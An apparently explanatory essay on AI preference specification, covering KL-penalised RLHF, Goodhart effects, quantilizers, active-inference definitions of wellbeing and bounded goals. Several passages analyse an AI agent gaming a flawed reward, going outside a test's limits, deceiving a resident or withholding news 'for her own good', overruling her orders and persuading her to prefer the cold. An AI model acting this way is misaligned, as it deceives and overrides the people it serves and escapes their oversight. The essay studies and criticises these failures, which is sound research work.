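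### Reward as evidence

Suppose the family gives the resident a chatbot that answers questions about heating. One possible answer tells her to switch the heating off overnight in January. The reference policy gives this answer a probability of 0.001. The people who compared answers liked the saving, so this answer's reward is mistakenly 5 higher than every other answer's.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the trained model as the posterior. (Control as inference uses the same device.) With β = 1, we can shift the rewards so that the harmful answer scores 0 and the others −5 without changing π*, and then treat exp(r) as the probability that an answer counts as good. Out of a million answers from the reference policy, a filter that keeps each answer with that probability would keep all of the roughly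 1,000 harmful ones and 0.67% of the other 999,000, or about 6,730. The harmful answer would make up 13% of what remains, which is its probability under π*.

| β | Harmful answer starts at 1 in 1,000 | Harmful answer starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | 99.9998% | 99.8% |

Training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(5/β). That factor is about 148 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.5, so a modest change in β can turn an occasional fault into the usual answer. A low reference probability delays this, but only a probability of exactly zero would prevent it, and language models assign every text a probability above zero.

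The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty has this form, but it can't make the reward correct. Observations of the house corrected the heating agent's belief prior, whereas here the reward model's score corrects the prior, and if that score is wrong, successful training reproduces the mistake. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and cite two studies in which the people comparing answers agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. They also concede that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β.

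### How far to trust a flawed reward

A flawed reward can improve a model before harming it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious score that is highest for the worst answer, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The table applies the formula to these numbers.

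| β | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.400 |

The reward is right about the two common answers, so a strong penalty still lets the model improve. As the penalty weakens, the worst answer's lead of 0.02 in reward outweighs its low starting probability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues more generally that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward leads to catastrophe, unless the reward carries an astronomical amount of information. It also argues that an agent kept loosely near a base distribution can still benefit from an imperfect reward. Choosing β is difficult because a developer doesn't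 know the true acceptabilities, which we used to pick 0.05 in the example.

Experimental results differ on how much the penalty for diverging from the reference policy contributes. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that it helped a lot with an ordinary reward model, but was unnecessary with one adjusted to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an earlier finding that, for the same divergence, training with an explicit penalty achieved a higher flawed reward than stopping early, but no higher true reward.

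Some developers have since dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale projects that trained reasoning models without it. This weakens Korbak and colleagues' claim that the method succeeds by staying close to a target distribution rather than by maximising reward. However, at least one of the projects computed the reward with rules, and a rule that checks an answer may leave less room for error than a model of human approval. The 2026 paper's description of the penalty as a "last-resort hedge" seems fair, since the penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward.

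### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The chatbot's reward was wrong by 5, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines errors that occasionally have no practical limit. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper defines the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and calls the error heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

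Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. A new policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it produces errors above t with probability 10/t. The table compares this error with a light-tailed one, which exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

| Error | t | New chance of exceeding t | Gain in expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.082 nats |
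| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 nats |
| Light-tailed | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 nats |
| Light-tailed | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the policy can keep the same gain while its divergence shrinks towards zero. Its answers are then almost always the same as the reference policy's, so the true value barely changes. The formula for π* also no longer defines a policy, because Z is infinite. With a light tail, the divergence stays at about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit.

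They then examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so this kind of failure wasn't a practical threat to that model. However, they couldn't search every text, and they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. They add that training may not find the bad policies even where they exist.

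Earlier experiments had shown models getting worse as training pushed up a flawed reward. Since the scores looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined such dependence by selecting outcomes with ever higher scores, without a KL penalty. When the true value and the error are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, the true value keeps rising whether or not the two are correlated. In their heavy-tailed example, the outcomes with the highest scores have the lowest true values, and selection drives the true value to zero.

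The reassuring part of this result doesn't hold for every light-tailed error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is large when the true value is ordinary and zero otherwise. Selecting for a higher total of true value plus error soon stops improving the true value, because nearly all the highest totals come from ordinary answers with large errors.

A different penalty can help with heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence,

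D_α(P‖Q) = ln[Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)] / (α − 1),

which approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. A higher α penalises a policy more for making a few rare answers much more common. With α = 2, both heavy-tailed rows of the table have a divergence of 4.6 nats, so moving to rarer errors no longer makes the gain cheaper. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in reward, provided the tail falls faster than any power of t. That excludes the 1/t² example.

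They also trained a small language model with one reward model and evaluated it with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10. Under the KL penalty, the evaluator's scores rose and then collapsed. With α between 2 and 10, they generally rose and levelled off. The experiment supports the mechanism, but the heavy tails were artificial, and the evaluator was also a model and could be wrong.

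### Imitating people in unfamiliar situations

The penalty also depends on the reference policy being safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that the reference policy is usually an imitation of people, and can allow things those people would never do. If a carer never turns the heating off in a frost, but the imitator gives turning it off a probability of 0.01, the imitator still predicts the carer very well. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the carer.

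More data may not help. Suppose an imitator has years of records of how carers heat houses, none of which include a power cut. One hypothesis is that carers will go on behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until the first power cut and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both fit the records equally well, so the records can't change their relative probability. If the second takes 10 more bits to describe, an ideal Bayesian imitator that favours short descriptions gives it about 1/1,024 of the probability of the first. When the power cut comes, the agent can maximise its reward for a one-time penalty of about 6.9 nats, however long it continues.

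Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. The penalty depends on how briefly the reward and the new event can be described, and on one other number, but not on how carefully the people being imitated behaved. Cohen and colleagues also show that simple events with no precedent keep occurring. Their imitator is an idealised algorithm that no computer can run, so they looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model.

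The agent played a teacher in a chat and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. Mixtral was both the reference policy and the student, and the agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the reference policy predicted more of them. Another language model judged the original Mixtral the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of those with the 10-nat agent.

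With a 10-nat budget, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. The experiment had only seven runs, one of which they discarded, and a silent teacher isn't dangerous. But it shows how little of the budget a simple habit can use when the reference policy predicts from what has just happened.

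*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent whose reward came from people's choices between clips of a video game. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. If a reference policy had a 50% chance of moving on at every step, however long the agent had already waited, staying another 100 steps would add a penalty of 69 nats for diverging from that policy. The added penalty would be almost zero if the reference policy had learned to expect an agent that had already waited to keep waiting.

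Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis gives it. If one hypothesis gives turning the heating on a probability of 0.9 and leaving it off 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1, and asks a person for help the remaining 0.2 of the time. As long as the true description of the carer is among the credible hypotheses, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the carer. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator for a large model, so the proposal remains untested.

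### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another way to use a base distribution, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem it addresses through the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

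A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make no action more than ten times as probable as it is under the reference policy. The probability of the chatbot's harmful answer therefore rises from 0.001 to at most 0.01, whether its reward is 5 or 5,000 too high. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, an error of 20 would make the harmful answer nearly certain. A quantilizer limits the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which depends only on the largest factor by which any action's probability increases. Drawing ten answers from the reference policy and keeping the highest-scoring one has a similar effect, and would give the harmful answer a probability of just under 1%.

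The same limit applies to good answers, so an excellent answer with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 100,000. The limit also has to apply to a whole course of action, because an agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately can make a harmful ten-step course 10 billion times as probable. If the base distribution is an imitation, the quantilizer inherits its mistakes. Researchers seem to have recently tested KL penalties far more than quantilizers, so it is hard to judge how much useful performance a current agent would lose with a quantilizer.

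### Agents with no P* to inspect

The heating agent's designer can read P* in a file, but no such file exists for a trained language model. If the developers use the penalty, the formula for π* describes the target of training, but the network may only approximate that target, and other stages of training also change the model.

Developers can partly recover the reward by comparing the model before and after training. At β = 1, the odds of the chatbot's harmful answer rose by a factor of 148, and ln 148 is about 5, the mistaken reward. But someone has to think of checking that answer, and nobody can check every answer. The calculation also treats the whole change as an effect of the reward, even if imperfect training caused some of it.

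Evaluators therefore have to infer what drives an agent from what it does and writes. Suppose an agent goes outside the limits of a test, and its notes are mostly about how the test is scored. Training that rewards high scores could cause this behaviour, but so could other things. Evaluators also couldn't tell from the notes whether a stronger KL penalty would have prevented it.

Before releasing a model, developers can also test whether it stays within its authorised scope. Such tests can reveal faults that nobody could have found by inspecting the model's weights, but only in situations the testers thought to set up.

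## Whether a specified preference captures wellbeing

The family asked the designer to keep the resident well, but the designer defined P* over temperatures. An agent with accurate sensors and beliefs could follow P* exactly and still fail to keep the resident well. A designer might therefore try to specify wellbeing directly.

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose a definition for any agent that has a model of the world:

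wellbeing(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t).

Here d is the data the agent has at time t, and P(d) is the probability its own generative model assigns to d. Statisticians call this probability the evidence for the model. Harm is therefore the same quantity as surprise, measured in nats. The resident's harm depends on her model of the world, not on the heating agent's.

The definition follows from how active inference treats goals. If a person's model describes how things should go from her point of view, improbable data are a sign that something has gone wrong. The definition works well for body temperature, because a healthy person's model assigns hypothermia a very low probability.

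Da Costa and colleagues likewise define an agent as aligned with someone if its behaviour is probable under her model, so an assistant scores well if it does what she intended rather than something that surprises her. They concede that this isn't enough, because a rock lying still does exactly what she expects but doesn't help her.

### A First Law of Robotics

To describe an agent that does help, they turn to Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Their agent infers the resident's model from what she observes and does, much as the agent in an assistance game infers her reward. It then estimates her harm, h, and ranks its actions by

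G = KL[P(h|a, d) ‖ P*(h|d)] + E[−ln P(o|h, d)],

where d is now the agent's own data. The first term compares the harm it predicts after action a with a preferred distribution over her harm. The second is ambiguity, which gives the agent a reason to find out how she is, for instance by asking. Da Costa and colleagues offer this as an illustration. Building such an agent would require an ability to represent people whose models differ from its own, which they say researchers have yet to develop.

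The formula leaves the shape of P*(h) open. One suggestion is an exponential decay, such as P*(h) = e⁻ʰ, which makes every extra nat of harm equally bad. But it gives harm above 2 nats a probability of e⁻², or about 0.135, so an agent that matched it exactly would leave the resident worse off than that about one day in seven. The faulty boiler had the same problem. The other suggestion is a soft threshold, which at 2 nats would nearly rule out such days but would give the agent little reason to reduce her harm from 1.9 to 0.1.

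The agent also needs a planning horizon. Because it works from her model, it plans only as far ahead as it thinks she does. If she never thinks beyond the weekend, it has no reason to get the boiler serviced before winter. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that people may want protection from events they can't foresee. They expect the problem to ease when an agent serves several people, because it would then plan as far ahead as the most far-sighted of them. That wouldn't help this resident, because she lives alone.

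To cover several people, the designer needs a joint distribution over all their harms. Da Costa and colleagues suggest multiplying identical distributions together, so that each person counts equally and independently, though they call the choice a complex ethical question beyond the scope of their paper. Counting people equally doesn't settle how to share harm between them, such as whether the agent should leave the resident with 4 nats of harm and a neighbour with none, or leave each of them with 2.

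| P* for each person | Penalty for 4 and 0 | Penalty for 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to exp(−h) | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional to exp(−h²) | 16 | 8 |

With the first curve the agent doesn't care who bears the harm, and with the second it prefers to spread it.

Nats are also an awkward unit for comparing people. If the neighbour sorts her days into three equally likely kinds and the resident sorts hers into ten, every day scores ln 3 = 1.10 nats for the neighbour and ln 10 = 2.30 for the resident. A threshold of 2 nats would put the resident permanently over the limit because she makes finer distinctions. Da Costa and colleagues recognise that the estimate depends on how coarsely the agent models the other person, and would choose the level of detail that best explains the data. But that level may not be fair for comparing her with someone else.

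### When relief counts as harm

Suppose the resident has arthritis, and her model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a painful day. A painful day scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 nats, and a day without pain scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. Under this definition, relief harms her, and an agent following the First Law would have a reason to withhold a new painkiller.

She would eventually learn to expect relief, but it would still score worse than pain. Suppose she has counted 90 painful days out of 100 and adds each new day to the count. After 80 days without pain, she thinks the next day is equally likely to be painful or not. Those 80 days add up to 93 nats of harm, whereas 80 more painful days would have added up to 6. Relief scores worse on every day, however long the horizon, because after k more painful days she gives another painful day a probability of (90 + k)/(100 + k), whereas after k pain-free days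 she gives another pain-free day a probability of only (10 + k)/(100 + k).

A more detailed model helps a little. If her doctor has convinced her that the painkiller works nine times in ten, a pain-free day after taking it scores −0.105. But a painful day without the painkiller scores the same, so the agent still has no reason to fetch it.

The definition also has trouble with pleasant surprises. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave people a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Their happiness from moment to moment depended on the gap between how likely a reward had seemed and whether it came. A win with a probability of 0.2 should therefore please people more than one with a probability of 0.8. But it carries 1.61 nats of surprise against 0.22, so the definition counts it as the more harmful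 of the two. (Momentary happiness in a game is only a small part of how someone's life goes.)

Da Costa and colleagues call their definition "fairly established" in the active inference literature, but two of the works they cite give it less support than that. In *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework*, Smith, Varshney and colleagues (2022) say that equating wellbeing with low free energy (the bound on surprise that agents calculate in practice) is probably too simple for people, and that nobody had tested the link. They point out that in some circumstances the belief that one is worthless may fit the evidence best, so adopting it would lower a person's free energy while making her miserable. They also describe someone who comes home from work exhausted, with her body far from its preferred state, and thinks better of herself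 because the exhaustion supports her idea of herself as a hard worker.

Kiverstein and Miller (2023), in *Playfulness and the meaningful life*, decline to commit to any account of flourishing. They link feeling good to reducing error faster than expected, and use this to explain play, in which people create uncertainty so that they can resolve it. Someone who starts a hard crossword faces more surprise than someone who stares at a wall, but usually enjoys the time more.

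### Telling preferences from expectations

The best reply to the painful-day example is that the resident's preferences should count, rather than what she has learned to expect. She expects pain but would prefer not to have it. If her preference distribution gives a painful day a probability of 0.1 and a pain-free day 0.9, the painful day scores −2.30 and the pain-free day −0.105, so the pain-free day correctly scores higher.

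An engineer can build an agent whose preferences are separate from its beliefs. The heating agent stores P* separately, and Smith and colleagues describe models with one set of parameters for preferences and others for beliefs about states. But Da Costa and colleagues' definition uses the evidence for the person's whole generative model, and they write that in active inference "expectations are preferences". They also let preferences depend on past data, so that an agent can learn them. If the resident learned her preferences by counting, she would learn to prefer pain after a long run of painful days, just as some agents on the frozen lake learned to prefer holes.

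The reply also assumes that people have separate preferences for an agent to find, which theorists dispute. *Active inference and speech motor control* discusses the objection, raised in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, that a single prediction can't represent one outcome as the likeliest and another as the one a person wants, as when a patient expects pain but wants relief. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, defend the theory by giving some predictions, called "first priors", priority over others. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, considers the division between belief and desire unnecessary and defines desire as a form of inference. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that even if the mathematics has no term for desire, the theory is compatible with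 explaining people by what they believe and want.

The idea of first priors is useful to the designer only if someone can find out which of the resident's predictions have priority. Her expectation of pain may be as firm as any of her preferences. An agent that watches her stay in her chair all morning can't easily tell whether she likes it there or has given up on the stairs, since different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour.

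### Deceiving or overruling her for her own good

Even if a person's preferences are specified correctly, the definition scores the data that reach her, so an agent can reduce her measured harm by controlling those data. Suppose her preference distribution gives a probability of 0.01 to hearing that her sister is seriously ill. The news would add 4.6 nats of harm, which an agent that answers her telephone could prevent by not passing on the message. This is like the delusion box, except that the agent would be controlling her data instead of its own.

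If the definition uses her learned expectations, the agent can also reduce her measured harm by narrowing her life, which is a version of the dark room problem. Suppose she is equally likely to spend an afternoon in any of seven ways, so that each afternoon counts as ln 7 = 1.95 nats of harm. If the agent makes six of them impossible, she will learn to expect the seventh, and the measured harm will fall almost to zero.

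Da Costa and colleagues warn that understanding people doesn't make an agent benevolent, because a competitor can use a good model of someone to manipulate her. They add that even a benevolent agent may deceive someone if this improves her wellbeing, as people do with white lies.

The agent would not always obey, either. Asimov's Second Law requires robots to follow orders unless this conflicts with the First, and Da Costa and colleagues expect their agent to learn this behaviour because disobedience harms people by surprising them. But if the resident orders the heating off on a frosty night, and the agent predicts 1 nat of harm from overruling her and 3 from the cold, it leaves the heating on. Da Costa and colleagues accept that such an agent would act against explicit orders if it thought this would make people better off, even without their knowledge. They suggest limiting what it can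 do until it understands people well enough. That seems sensible, but someone has to decide when its understanding is good enough, and an agent with a wrong model of the resident could be just as confident as one with the right model.

### What three theories of wellbeing would ask for

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and a designer who specifies wellbeing has to take a side. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists say some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

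| Theory | What P* would cover | Difficulty for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How she feels | Feelings are hard to measure, and comforting lies count as benefits |
| Desire satisfaction | Whatever she wants, including things she will never observe | She may want something because she is misinformed or has given up on anything better |
| Objective list | Health, friendship, knowledge and so on | Someone else may write the list and overrule her |

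Suppose her son is in hospital and asks the agent to tell her that he is on holiday. She believes it and has a pleasant week. According to hedonism, she is no worse off that week. On a desire-satisfaction theory she is worse off, because she wants him to be well and would want to know that he isn't. She is also worse off on an objective-list theory that includes knowledge. The log-evidence definition agrees with hedonism here, because nothing she hears is surprising, but differs from it in the painkiller case. If P encodes her preferences, the definition resembles a desire-satisfaction theory on which her desires count as satisfied when her experience matches them, even if the world doesn't. If P encodes her learned expectations, the definition doesn't match any of the three theories.

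Economists have long used preference satisfaction as a stand-in for welfare. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes the objection that people can be misinformed. The paper distinguishes revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. If the resident sets the thermostat to 18 because a leaflet for healthy adults recommended it, her revealed preference is 18, but her ideal preference may be 21. The agent could tell her that frail people need warmer rooms, which would be better than guessing what she would choose if she knew.

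*A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* (Mauro, 2026), a newer active inference account, describes wellbeing as a "viability corridor" rather than a single score. The corridor is a range that a person maintains as her circumstances change. The paper also separates happiness from a sense of purpose and from richness of experience. The corridor is close to a viable set, and it removes the pressure to reduce surprise to zero. But the person's expectations about how she prefers to feel define the corridor, so it can move when those expectations change.

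### Preferences that adapt to bad conditions

People who have gone without something for long enough often stop wanting it. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, and Li cites the economist Amartya Sen's objection that such preferences are a poor guide to welfare. Active inference has a formal counterpart. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* proposes that when people get used to repeated stress, their goal preferences become less precise. *Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus Explained by the Free Energy Principle* describes this loss of precision as a last resort when no policy can reach the preferred states. Flattening the preference distribution moves probability to states the person can reach, which then seem more acceptable.

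Suppose the resident's preferences start out the same as the designer's P*, and her boiler leaves the house cold all winter. The table shows harm measured against her preferences.

| Her preferences for cold, comfortable, hot | Harm in a cold house | Harm in a comfortable house |
|---|---|---|
| At first: 0.09, 0.90, 0.01 | 2.41 | 0.11 |
| Flattened: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Adapted to the cold: 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.66 |

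When her preferences flatten, the harm to her in the cold house falls by more than half, although the house is no warmer. She now scores the same in either house, so an agent that goes by her current preferences has no reason to get the boiler mended. If she adapts fully, mending it would count as harming her. Smith and colleagues describe the same drawback in people, who may feel less stress but stay in unhealthy relationships because they no longer expect anything better.

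The designer could keep using the person's preferences from before the boiler failed, but adapting isn't always a loss. A woman who goes deaf may stop wanting concerts and take up painting, and an agent that measured her against her old preferences would count her as harmed for the rest of her life. Kiverstein and Miller think people need goals that survive some difficulty, but must also be willing to revise goals that the evidence shows are out of reach. The formula records only that the preference became flatter, so it misses the relevant difference between the two cases, which is that somebody could have mended the boiler but nobody could restore the woman's hearing.

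### Preferences, values and the systems that shape them

Developers who train language models on human preferences also tend to take those preferences as given. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this approach "preferentist". They reject its assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, because people construct preferences from reasons and values. The resident might prefer 18 degrees because she is thrifty, because she dislikes stuffy air, or because she doesn't want to be a nuisance. P* would be the same in all three cases, but help with her fuel bill might change her preference only in the first.

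They also object to the assumption that a person can rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose the resident can't decide between a quiet evening at 20 degrees and an evening at 18 with friends who keep opening the door. If she valued them equally, raising the quiet evening to 20.5 degrees should decide the matter, but she may be just as undecided. P* can't represent this, because if two options have equal probability, anything better than one must also be better than the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that leave some pairs unranked, such as a range of utilities for each outcome.

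Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards. For the heating agent, they might include telling the resident the truth and asking before it overrules her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. The designer would not have to rank everything in the resident's life, but a standard such as "keep a frail person's rooms warm enough" would still need a specific temperature.

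*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current ways of fine-tuning language models treat preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably help to form the preferences they serve. They draw on research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, and favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Asking the resident whether she is "warm enough" or "still cold" may therefore partly create her answer. She may also have several preferences at once, because she wants the heating on now, is saving for her granddaughter's wedding and thinks of herself as someone who doesn't complain.

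An agent can have a reason to change her preferences. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 0.2 for the fuel needed to keep the house comfortable. Under her original preferences, the total penalty for heating the house is 0.105 + 0.2 = 0.305. If the agent can persuade her to prefer the cold, as in the last row of the table above, the penalty for leaving the heating off is only 0.223. If the agent scores each plan by the preferences she will have afterwards, it will therefore persuade her. Scoring plans by her present preferences removes this incentive, because the penalty for a cold house is then still 2.41, but the agent may then resist changes she would welcome.

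Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences change, so that people's values develop in ways they endorse on reflection, with good information and without manipulation. This explains what is wrong with talking the resident into liking the cold. It doesn't rule out all influence, and they point out that moral education and public health programmes deliberately try to shape preferences. But someone still has to specify what counts as manipulation or as endorsement on reflection, which may be no easier than specifying wellbeing.

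### Specifying safety instead

A designer could instead specify only that the agent keep the resident safe. This avoids much of the disagreement about wellbeing, because hypothermia is bad for her on all three theories. It is painful, she doesn't want it, and it damages her health. The designer also doesn't have to rank evenings with friends against quiet ones. But safety requires several things that a distribution over wellbeing doesn't provide.

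Capturing wellbeing requires a judgement of how bad each outcome is, separate from how likely it is. If the resident gives a surprise party and a fall on the stairs a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, both count as 6.9 nats of harm under the log-evidence definition. Somebody has to list the dangerous outcomes, and the agent has to be able to recognise them.

The designer then has to set a limit on their probability over some period. If the family accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the house falls below 12 degrees during a 100-day winter, the agent can allow a chance of only about 4 in 10 million per hour. The limit has to be a constraint that no gain in comfort can outweigh, and giving such temperatures a tiny probability in P* doesn't create one.

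The specification also has to identify which changes are irreversible. Da Costa and colleagues see a similarity between penalising significant, irreversible changes and the caution they expect from expected free energy. But the risk term compares predicted states with P* and doesn't account for whether anyone can reverse them. An evening at 15 degrees has the same risk whether a window is open or the pipes have burst, unless the plan extends far enough to include the following days. Closing the window lets the house warm up again, but the burst pipes may have taken it out of the viability kernel.

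The designer must also decide which dangers the agent is responsible for. If it is responsible only for dangers it creates, it can let the boiler fail in a frost. If it must also prevent harm from other causes, as in Asimov's law, it has a reason to control anything that might hurt her, including the stairs and her visitors. The designer might therefore add rules for the agent's own conduct, such as never deceiving her or disabling the off switch, and make them apply even when the agent predicts that breaking them would make her safer.

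A person may also knowingly accept some dangers. If she would rather risk a fall at home than move into a care home, a strict limit on the probability of falls overrides her preference. The designer has to ask her how much risk she is willing to take, so even a safety specification depends on her preferences, though on far fewer of them.

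## Designs meant to limit the harm from a wrong preference

Nobody can guarantee that P* is right, so some researchers try to limit the harm if it is wrong. Assistance games leave the agent unsure of its goal, and quantilizers limit how far it strays from familiar behaviour. Other proposals give the agent goals it can fully satisfy, rely on a caution that some theorists find in expected free energy itself, or use preferences that people can read and correct.

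### Goals that an agent can satisfy

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2025) argues for goals modelled on the needs of living things. Both too much and too little food harm an animal, and eating doesn't make up for a lack of water. An agent that has to meet several such goals at once gains nothing by piling up one resource. Pihlakas expects such goals to reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

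A bounded goal can contain the damage from a wrong preference, as with the mistaken limit of 18 degrees. An agent that holds the house at 18 leaves the resident three degrees too cold, however capable it is. If the agent instead earned a point for every unit of fuel it saved, without limit, she would get colder as it found more ways to save.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, give formulas for goals with and without a natural limit. For a variable with level H and target H*, the agent pays

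penalty = 10 × |H − H*| if |H − H*| > 10, and 0 otherwise,

so an excess costs as much as a shortage. For a goal with no natural limit, such as money, the reward for raising a total from T to T′ is

R = log₁.₀₁(T′) − log₁.₀₁(T).

Ten more units are worth 9.6 to an agent that has 100 units but 1.0 to an agent that has 1,000, so an agent with two such goals does best by attending to both.

Pihlakas compares safety goals to constraints in an optimisation problem and cites a proposal that an agent should meet each safety goal to a set threshold before any other gain counts. Under that rule, the agent that let the house settle at 16.5 degrees to save fuel would have to bring it back to 18 before saving fuel. But the rule covers only the goals the designer specified, so it doesn't help with a variable the designer forgot, such as air quality.

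### Learners that can't keep a level in range

Pihlakas released a set of test environments in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The eight main environments are small grids in which an agent moves among food, water and other objects. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each environment. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had one practice episode and one test episode of 400 steps. Hand-written rules gave a rough upper bound. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes. Its second row is for DQN, the algorithm that did best on these tasks.

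| Agent | Collect food without limit | Keep food in range | Keep food and drink in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN collected food as well as the hand-written rules did, but when it had to keep its food level in range, it did no better than an agent moving at random. Using the same layout for training and testing raised its best score only to −72.91. The rules' results show that the task is possible, but the total scores don't separate overeating from undereating, so the learners may have overeaten or may have failed to learn.

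In one environment, food regrows more slowly when little of it is left. The random agent scored 9.04 there, compared with 4.67 for the best learner and 0.64 for the rules. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes so long to find any food that the food has time to spread across the map, so a good score in this environment isn't evidence of restraint.

### Language models that start well

For *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose removed the grid and tested GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on the goals alone. At each step, the model received the current levels, a separate reward for each goal and the full history, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps on each of four tasks.

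GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly succeeded at keeping a single variable near its target, but did less well at harvesting a renewable resource. If an agent takes h units from a stock of P, the next stock is (P − h + 1)^1.1, up to a limit of 20. An agent that waits for the stock to reach 20 can then take 5 units at every step, because (20 − 5 + 1)^1.1 is about 21.1, which returns the stock to its limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach 20 but kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth.

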